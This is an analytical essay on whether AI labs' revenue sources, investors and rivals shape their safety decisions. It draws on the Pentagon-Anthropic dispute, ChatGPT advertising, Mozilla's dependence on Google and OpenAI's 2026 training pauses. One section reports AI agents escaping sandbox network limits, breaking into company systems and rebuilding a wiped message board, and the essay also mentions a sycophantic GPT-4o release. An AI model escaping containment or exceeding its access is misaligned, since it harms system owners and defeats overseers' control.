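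Plover should pay for the audit if it thinks there is more than a 21% chance (30 ÷ 144) that the bank will otherwise leave. The bank's head of technology could create that much doubt with one phone call. For subscribers to have the same effect, 21% of them would have to cancel over the same issue, and each of them knows that their own $20 a month will make no difference.

The bank is in a weak position because it has built Plover's assistant into its fraud checks and would have to spend $50 million to replace it. If the audit is worth $5 million a year to the bank, recovering that cost would take ten years, so Plover can safely ignore its threat to leave. The threat would be much more credible if the bank already used a second supplier alongside Plover and could switch for $2 million.

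### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months' revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who sign non-cancelable multi-year deals, in effect paying them to give up the option to leave, which Hirschman calls exit.

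Anthropic's revenue has become less concentrated. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% in 2025. In 2026 the five largest together supplied about 25%, and none supplied more than 10%. At the third-quarter pace, those five still spend an average of more than $3 billion a year each, so any of them could expect access to senior executives.

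*Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that investors have guessed that the two large customers of 2025 were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both let their users choose among models from several companies, so either could shift work away from Claude quickly. By contrast, Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, argues that large companies that use Claude directly have built it so deeply into their engineering and compliance systems that they would not switch to a better rival model.

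OpenAI depends much more on individuals. Rolfes estimated in June that consumers supplied 50% to 60% of its revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage fees from developers, and advertising. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, but most of them pay nothing, so when a free user leaves, OpenAI loses only the chance to show them advertisements or sell them a subscription.

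| Who pays | What they mostly reward | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Businesses | Reliability, security, low prices | Roughly 40% to 50% | About 80% from usage fees |
| Consumers | Convenience and an agreeable assistant | 50% to 60% (June estimate) | At most about 20% |
| Advertisers | Sales they can trace to an advertisement | 4% to 6% | None |
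| Governments | Security and freedom to use the product as they choose | Not published | Not published |
| Cloud resellers | Sales of their own cloud services | Not published | 48%, mostly counted above as business sales |

金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue from all subscriptions at $789 million in 2025, or 17% of that year's revenue. Consumers account for at most that share, because teams at work also buy subscriptions.

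### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman said in 2024 that he thought of advertising as a "last resort", according to The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026). OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users in February 2026. By the end of August, tens of thousands of advertisers were spending at a rate of $1 billion a year. The rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate followed a shopping spike and may not last. The last two rates are 4% and 6% of OpenAI's total annualized sales of about $50 billion.

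Before launching advertisements in ChatGPT, OpenAI promised that they would not influence its answers and that advertisers would not see users' conversations. But advertisers want evidence that their money produces sales. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies had complained publicly about not seeing results a few days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure. OpenAI could improve results by using more of what people tell ChatGPT or by blurring the line between advertisements and answers. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the advertisements began, feared that the company would eventually give in to such incentives.

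No single advertiser has much influence over a company that has many. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook to protest against hateful posts, but Facebook's revenue from July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier because millions of smaller advertisers stayed. Advertisers are more likely to influence OpenAI when they all want the same thing, as investors did when they all wanted OpenAI to remove the caps on their returns. Even then, OpenAI could refuse advertisers while they supply 6% of its revenue, unlike Meta, which gets nearly all of its revenue from advertising.

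Anthropic has no advertising business, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has no plan to start one. It bought commercials during the 2026 Super Bowl to publicize this difference from competitors, so it evidently thought some customers would choose an assistant because it has no ads.

### Amazon and Google as salesmen

Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of Anthropic and also sell Claude through their cloud services. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) gives 48% for the first half of 2026, but 星島日報's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) notes that this figure also includes Microsoft.

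Amazon resells Claude to its own clients. If it stopped, many of them could buy from Anthropic directly, so Anthropic would lose much less than the sales it makes through Amazon. It would still lose some clients, because companies like to put software on a cloud bill they already pay, and a new supplier can take months to pass their security checks.

Amazon and Google, which resell Claude, have reasons both to promote it and to hold it back. In 2025 Anthropic paid them about 16% of the sales they made, a total of $351 million. They also sell computing to Anthropic and, as shareholders, gain when it grows. But both make competing models. They can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and Anthropic warned investors that this could affect how they allocate computing and promote Claude. They also collect customers' payments. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and 60% of it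 was due through these two companies, so a dispute with either could delay payments from customers who had no complaint.

Amazon or Google could therefore hurt Anthropic by using its roles as supplier, reseller and source of finance all at once. Selling its shares would do less harm. Still, the fees give each company a reason to want Anthropic's safety record to be good enough for banks and hospitals, and neither has publicly asked Anthropic to change a safety decision.

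### Mozilla's one large payer

Mozilla is a mission-led company that has no outside investors but gets most of its money from one source, Google. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox web browser. People use Firefox for free. Google pays Mozilla to make Google Search the browser's default and earns the money back from advertisements.

In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in the US government's case against Google that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through payments like these, and the government asked him to ban them. Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the case in May 2025 that Firefox produced about 90% of Mozilla's revenue and that about 85% of that came from Google, which means Google supplied roughly 77% of Mozilla's revenue. Muhlheim said that losing the money would force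 deep cuts, which would make Firefox worse and drive away users, and that this spiral could put the browser out of business.

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was the obvious replacement, but Muhlheim expected Microsoft to offer less if Google could not bid against it. Mozilla had already made Yahoo the default for American users in 2014, found that many of them disliked the change, and gone back to Google in 2017. Google's leverage comes partly from Firefox users' preference for its search engine.

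Mozilla exists to keep the web open and competitive, yet Google did not have to ask it to oppose a ban on Google's payments to browsers, a remedy meant to weaken Google's dominance in search. Mozilla also had a good argument, since Firefox is one of the few browsers that do not run on technology from Google or Apple, and the ban might have forced it to shut down. Judge Mehta largely accepted this argument in September 2025, when he barred exclusive deals but let the payments continue.

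Mozilla has not always deferred to Google, its main source of revenue. In 2019 Firefox began blocking many advertising trackers by default, although Google was the world's largest advertising company. Google may have tolerated this because Firefox still sent it valuable searches, or because cutting off a small rival during an antitrust investigation would have looked terrible. Mozilla's nonprofit owner kept real discretion over the product but had much less over anything that threatened the payments.

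### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense agreed in July 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, and Claude was soon running on the department's classified networks. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

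On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to cancel the contract, invoke a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, or label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation is intended for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Amodei refused on February 26, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and another that it was indispensable.

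The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic received formal notice on March 5, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only contractors' use of Claude in work for the Pentagon.

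The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Because the rulings concerned different laws, the California ruling did not lift the designation upheld in Washington. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

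The lost contract was small. Even if the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, that would have been little more than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February. The designation threatened far more revenue because it worried other customers. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the California court in March that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Instead, annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to Rolfes.

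Nobody knows how much faster Anthropic might have grown without the dispute, and Rao had an interest in describing the harm as large. But the dispute did not cripple the company. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes could still cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that companies routinely issue such warnings.

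By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Claude, according to its statement in Fortune (2026), and it said it would no longer rely on one provider. The move took less than four months. Few customers are as determined to switch as the Pentagon was, but its speed is evidence against the idea that large organizations cannot leave a provider once they have built its model into their work.

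### Leaving is different from punishing

The Pentagon acted first as a customer. It wanted Anthropic's product without certain limits, and when Anthropic refused, it bought from another company, as any business may. Anthropic could refuse because its other customers supplied nearly all its revenue. Mozilla could not have refused Google in the same way, because it relied on Google for most of its revenue.

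The designation went further because it restricted what other buyers could do. Private companies have limited power to do this. In 2017, Walmart reportedly told some of its technology suppliers not to use Amazon's cloud for the services they ran for Walmart. But Walmart could not apply that rule across a whole government, defend it on grounds of national security, or prevent two unrelated companies from trading with each other.

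In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers could not buy them until Anthropic restored them on July 1. No customer has that power over a company, and the government no longer needed to be one to have leverage, since it had stopped buying from Anthropic months earlier.

Earning enough from customers protects a company against losing a buyer, but much less against a state that can ban its product. Even a company with $200 billion in the bank would have had to withdraw those models. Money would help it survive the lost sales and pay for lawyers, which may be why Anthropic could afford to keep fighting. A company with five months of cash might have accepted the Pentagon's terms before any court had ruled.

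### Do customers pay for safety?

Businesses pay for some kinds of safety because they suffer when it fails. A hospital that buys translation software will pay more for a version that never drops the word "not", because it treats the patients and may be held responsible for the mistake. Companies also care whether an assistant leaks their files. But no buyer gets a comparable benefit from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon. The buyer either never notices this safeguard or finds that it blocks a legitimate question about vaccines.

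Consumers sometimes prefer the less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively and endorsed some of their worst ideas. OpenAI later admitted that users in its trials had liked the new version, and that it had released it even though some of its testers thought the model seemed slightly off. It withdrew the update within days in response to loud public complaints. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, attached users protested so strongly that it quickly brought the model back for subscribers, although critics still thought it too agreeable.

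The best evidence that customers will switch products for ethical reasons comes from the weekend after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. The QuitGPT campaign had been urging people to cancel ChatGPT since earlier that winter, partly because Brockman had given $25 million to a political group that supports Trump. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimates that on February 28 people in the United States removed the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate. Claude became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store.

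OpenAI changed the agreement within three days. Altman conceded that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, so pressure from customers may not have been the only cause. OpenAI also gave up little by making the change, because the Pentagon accepted the new wording and OpenAI kept the contract.

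The effect on OpenAI's revenue was probably slight. QuitGPT's organizers soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part, including people who had only shared the campaign online. If all of them had canceled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $360 million a year, about 1% of its expected revenue for 2026. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users that February and more than a billion by August.

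People who switched to Claude were also reacting to a dispute about surveillance and weapons, which is easier to follow than a dispute about how long a company tested its model. Much of the coordination among them came from news coverage. A shortened safety test normally gets no coverage, so customers don't learn of it and can't respond by leaving.

During the Pentagon dispute, the largest single buyer in the world left Anthropic because the company had kept two safety limits, while many individuals became customers for the same reason. Anthropic's revenue grew so quickly for other reasons, especially demand for its coding tools, that it is impossible to tell from its sales which group mattered more.

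### People with nothing to cancel

AI products can harm people who have never bought them. In early January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's assistant, had it alter photographs of real women and children to make them look undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The people in the photographs could complain, but most had no subscription to cancel, and the customers who made the images were getting what they wanted.

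xAI's first substantial response was to restrict image-making on its social network, X, to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the pictures but left the ability with the customers who brought in money. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Within about a week of its first restriction, xAI announced that it would stop Grok from undressing real people on X, including for subscribers. Governments and public anger achieved what the victims could not have achieved as buyers.

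An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a sale. The law can shift part of that cost to the buyer or the seller. If patients can sue a hospital over a bad translation, the hospital has a reason to demand better software, even though patients never deal with Larkspur. Liability works best when the victim can show which product caused the harm and the company can afford to pay. It works badly for a disaster that harms millions of people at once, because the damages would exceed the company's assets.

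## Whether the source of money changes safety decisions

Customers rarely learn that a company has shortened a safety test, so they put much less pressure on testing decisions than investors and rivals do. A lab may hurry because its funders want returns or because another lab may overtake it, and the record of its decisions usually looks the same in either case. Many decisions that critics blame on investors would have made just as much sense at a company with no investors and a strong competitor.

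### Investors or rivals

Tern, the invented AI laboratory, would lose $12 billion by delaying a model for six months, even if every other laboratory delayed too, and would have to ask investors for more cash sooner. If its rivals didn't delay, Tern would also permanently lose customers to them. An outsider who saw Tern cut the delay to three months couldn't tell which loss worried its board. They would learn more by watching what Tern did when only one of these pressures changed.

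| What changes | If investors are the main pressure | If rivals are the main pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tern receives $50 billion and its rivals carry on as before | Tern tests for longer | Little change |
| Every rival accepts the same delay and Tern's cash stays the same | Little change | Tern tests for longer |

Giving Tern extra cash would test whether investors are hurrying it more cleanly than a delay shared by all companies would. Investors may care about a delay mainly because they fear rivals. If so, they would accept a shared delay, and Tern would test for longer even if investors had been the ones hurrying it. Competition also adds to the pressure from investors, since Tern needs so much money largely because its rivals spend so much.

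Some real events come close to these tests. Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $117 billion without slowing any rival. If investors had been hurrying Anthropic, it should test equally dangerous models for longer in 2027 than it did in 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days, which weakened OpenAI's main competitor without giving OpenAI any money. But 19 days was too short to change a testing schedule, and OpenAI could have become more careful because it feared similar government action rather than because it faced less competition.

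Lab leaders mostly blame rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each lab does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if they all slowed down. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and that Altman, Musk and Hassabis largely agreed. Amodei added that the democracies' perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman told staff that month that rival labs might pause together. In November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks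 before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's reasoning that a lab can lose ground by holding back alone.

These statements are only modest evidence, because a chief executive can blame rivals without consequence but would find it awkward to blame investors while asking them for money.

### Anthropic and Gulf money

In a July 2025 Slack message obtained by WIRED, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He had earlier argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

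Amodei changed Anthropic's position on Gulf investment because of money and competition. He estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the region and thought that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. An AI company's need for outside money has rarely changed its position so openly. But rivals set the pace at the frontier, and he complained that other companies had already put Anthropic at a disadvantage by accepting closer ties with Gulf governments.

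The memo also describes how funders without votes can gain influence. Amodei wanted the Gulf states to have a purely financial stake but warned that the hope of further investment could give them some soft power and make later requests harder to refuse. He proposed taking whatever money came without conditions and refusing if the investors asked for more.

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) calls Anthropic's 2025 plan to accept Gulf investment an ethical reversal. The reversal was smaller than this suggests, because a fund linked to Abu Dhabi had already bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The money from that sale went to FTX's creditors, whereas the 2025 plan would bring money to Anthropic itself. Qatar's state investment fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025, and MGX, an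 Abu Dhabi investment company, joined its $30 billion round in February 2026.

The memo is strong evidence that the need for money changed whom Anthropic would accept as an investor, but it is not evidence about how Anthropic tests its models. In the same memo, Amodei still opposed building large training centers in the Gulf because he considered it a security risk to put the most powerful models there.

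### Anthropic's weaker promises

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It has since weakened the policy more than once. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it promised to protect its most capable models from theft by a narrower group of insiders than before. Opus 4 was the first model covered by that security standard.

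A larger change came in February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped the promise to stop unilaterally. Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk instead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the company had given in to market incentives.

The timing fits Kaplan's explanation better than it fits pressure from investors. Anthropic had announced the $30 billion round less than two weeks earlier, so it needed investors less than it had a month before. But it was also heading towards a share sale, and a promise to stop training could have frightened buyers. A draft of the policy that mentioned the share sale would be direct evidence of a funding motive, but no such evidence is public.

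Other companies' policies are better evidence of competitive pressure than an interview. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so a model might count as acceptable because a rival had already released something similar. If every company used this rule, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. Some commitments had also weakened over time without a clear explanation, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or merely wants fewer limits.

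### Less time to test

Staff at OpenAI have described two periods of hurried testing, including one before the launch of GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that executives wanted to release the model before Google's developer conference that May, which left safety staff nine days for testing. People familiar with the work said a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's own limit for persuasion. OpenAI had said it cut no corners, but admitted the launch was stressful for its teams.

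In this case, there is direct evidence that OpenAI was motivated by competition with Google, whose conference determined the deadline. OpenAI closed its $6.6 billion funding round five months later, and an impressive new model can only have helped it raise the money, but the staff who complained did not mention investors.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers now had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. Less than two weeks earlier, SoftBank had agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, so the company was under pressure from investors as well as competitors. Testers can reliably report how long they had, but they don't sit in meetings with investors, so their not mentioning funding is weak evidence that it played no part.

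### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped important training in 2026 while it needed outside money. It did so because of a series of escapes between May and July, in which AI agents in its internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into its own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that when OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, they built another within days.

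On August 18, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The company had found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

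EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not finished its safety work on them.

OpenAI said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not publish a figure. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, or about $123 million a day. If a pause delayed all of OpenAI's plans by its full length, the company would burn roughly that much extra for each day of the pause.

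| | First pause | Second pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 14 days | 11 days |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
| What set it off | The Hugging Face breach and early results from Astra | A research model reached the internet |
| Cash burned over the same number of days | $1.7 billion | $1.4 billion |

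The total of about $3.1 billion overstates the cost in that much of OpenAI's work continued, but it omits the cost of keeping the largest run on hold after the first pause ended and of any customers lost to rivals while OpenAI held models back. Monitoring now adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so the second pause cost less if OpenAI used any idle training computers to serve customers.

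The pauses are good evidence against the claim that a company in need of money cannot slow down. They are a weaker test of the claim that boards avoid what funders would dislike, because OpenAI had tens of billions of dollars in the bank and could pay for 25 days of delay without asking anyone. If the argument about investor dependence is right, trouble should arise when a delay costs more than a company can spare before its next funding arrives.

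Investors may not have disliked the pauses either. Another breach could have led to lawsuits and lost customers, and in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents of agents escaping, according to EconoTimes. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost, but that it was worth it to keep people confident in how American companies develop AI. An investor who planned to hold OpenAI's shares for years might agree. OpenAI found it harder to raise money that autumn but reportedly still raised some in November, so the pauses had not driven investors away.

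Anthropic's behavior in the same period is harder for the argument to explain. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down, although it had much more cash than OpenAI and was far closer to covering its own costs. If the need for investors' money were the main obstacle to a pause, Anthropic should have found pausing easier. OpenAI's breach was more serious, and that may be enough to explain the difference. But Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems, after checking roughly 141,000 of its own test records. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so a defender of the argument could reply that autumn 2026 was a bad time for it to announce a pause.

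### What Anthropic told its buyers

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its safety decisions may reduce their returns. A company that had to reassure funders above all would be unlikely to write this, and buyers with access to the warning still paid more than the suggested price.

However, the warning doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. It protects the company if shareholders later complain that they weren't told, and it would be just as true if Anthropic never gave up any money. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that, according to experts, the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. The article also mentions that Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning the motto.

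Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She expects the pressure to come partly from competitors, and asked whether American companies will rethink their guardrails if open Chinese models will answer almost any question. Anthropic could face that choice even if all its shareholders were happy to earn less.

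### Scores for labs with different funders

If investors make labs less safe, labs funded by their own or a parent company's profits should do better in independent assessments. Two assessments from December 2025 allow a rough comparison.

Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the 12 companies' safety policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs that process, and these four areas count equally. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the results. A company scored lower for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will.

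The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than written policies. Independent experts grade companies on dozens of indicators in six areas, including safety research, harm from current models and disclosure. The table gives the grades from the December 2025 edition.

| Company | Main source of money in 2025 | SaferAI's policy score | Future of Life Institute's grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
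| Anthropic | Investors | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors | 33% | C+ |
| xAI | Investors | 16% | D |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's profits | 20% | C |
| Meta | Its own profits | 21% | D |
| DeepSeek | Founder's hedge fund | No policy published | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both depended on investors, scored highest in both assessments. Their lead was widest in governance, where SaferAI gave Anthropic 49% and OpenAI 35%, compared with 15% for Meta and 12% for Google DeepMind. This is the opposite of what we would expect if depending on investors simply made companies less safe.

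The pattern is much weaker across SaferAI's full list. Two other companies that relied on investors, Magic and Cohere, scored 11% and 8%. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Naver, which could pay for AI from other business, scored 18%, 18%, 16% and 10%. The average is about 20% for the five companies that relied on investors and 17% for the six that did not. Without Anthropic, the first average also falls to 17%. The median is lower for the companies that relied on investors, at 16% compared with 18%. The remaining company, G42 of Abu Dhabi, scored 24%, but its state-linked backing fits neither group, and SaferAI had helped to write its policy.

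There are too few companies to isolate the effect of funding sources. Anthropic started with a stated focus on safety, which probably shaped both its policy and the kinds of investors it attracted. Meta gives away some of its models, DeepSeek works under Chinese law, and Cohere sells mainly to businesses. Any of these differences could change a company's score by more than the three points that separate the averages.

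The scores also depend heavily on what the assessors count. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, which a company can break. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety report it had promised. Assessments can also contain outdated facts. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation a year after xAI had dropped that status.

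Comparing one company before and after its funding changes would avoid many of these problems. DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, so its later grades may be more informative than the gap between its grades and Meta's. But its grades could also change for other reasons, such as the growing competition that year.

### Different structures, similar choices

Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, written for the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. She asks whether the three companies' legal structures affect what they do. Google, unlike the other two, belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, but all three say they exist to benefit humanity. Lévesque finds that they still "move to the beat of the market" and resolve any conflict in favor of financial interest.

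She attributes this mainly to the cost of training and running AI models. Companies must raise money to cover it, so she doubts that any of them has the right incentives to put humanity first when doing so would hurt its finances.

Her conclusion supports the view that legal structure matters less than its designers hoped, but it does not show that investors are the cause. Google could fund AI from advertising for years. If it made the same choices as two companies that had to raise money, the cause is more likely something all three share, such as competition or the wish for profit. Her wording is also too strong. OpenAI's pauses cost it money in the short run, and Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract over two safety limits. Either company may have expected to gain in the end, but if that expectation makes a decision financial, almost any decision could count, and the claim would be impossible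 to test.

### Whether committed capital prevents a slowdown

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the capital committed to computing "will not let the companies slow down". They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026. In their view, companies cannot take back the part already built, and investors have priced the rest expecting the companies to move fast.

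The claim that capital prevents a slowdown was already false, taken literally, when it was published in October. OpenAI had just paused twice, despite having larger computing commitments than almost any company in history. The pauses don't disprove the narrower claim that capital prevents a slowdown long enough to matter, because together they lasted less than four weeks.

The reasoning also conflates money already spent with money a company has committed to spend. Investors get little leverage from money already spent on a data center because they cannot withhold it. Purchase commitments do constrain a company, even without pressure from investors, because it must pay whether or not it releases a new model.

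Those bills limit how long a slowdown could last. Anthropic's commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. If it released no new models for a year during that period and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter 2026 level of about $67 billion a year, it would be about $50 billion short before paying its employees. A company with $200 billion in savings could get through one such year, but probably not three. It might also lose customers to rivals that had kept releasing models, which would reduce its revenue.

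Rosenbacke and colleagues treat competition as the main obstacle to pausing and capital as a further one. They write that a lab that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world safer. For now they ask labs only to publish who can stop a model and whether anyone has used or tested that power, because a lab can do this without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. OpenAI can already show that someone there has used that power.
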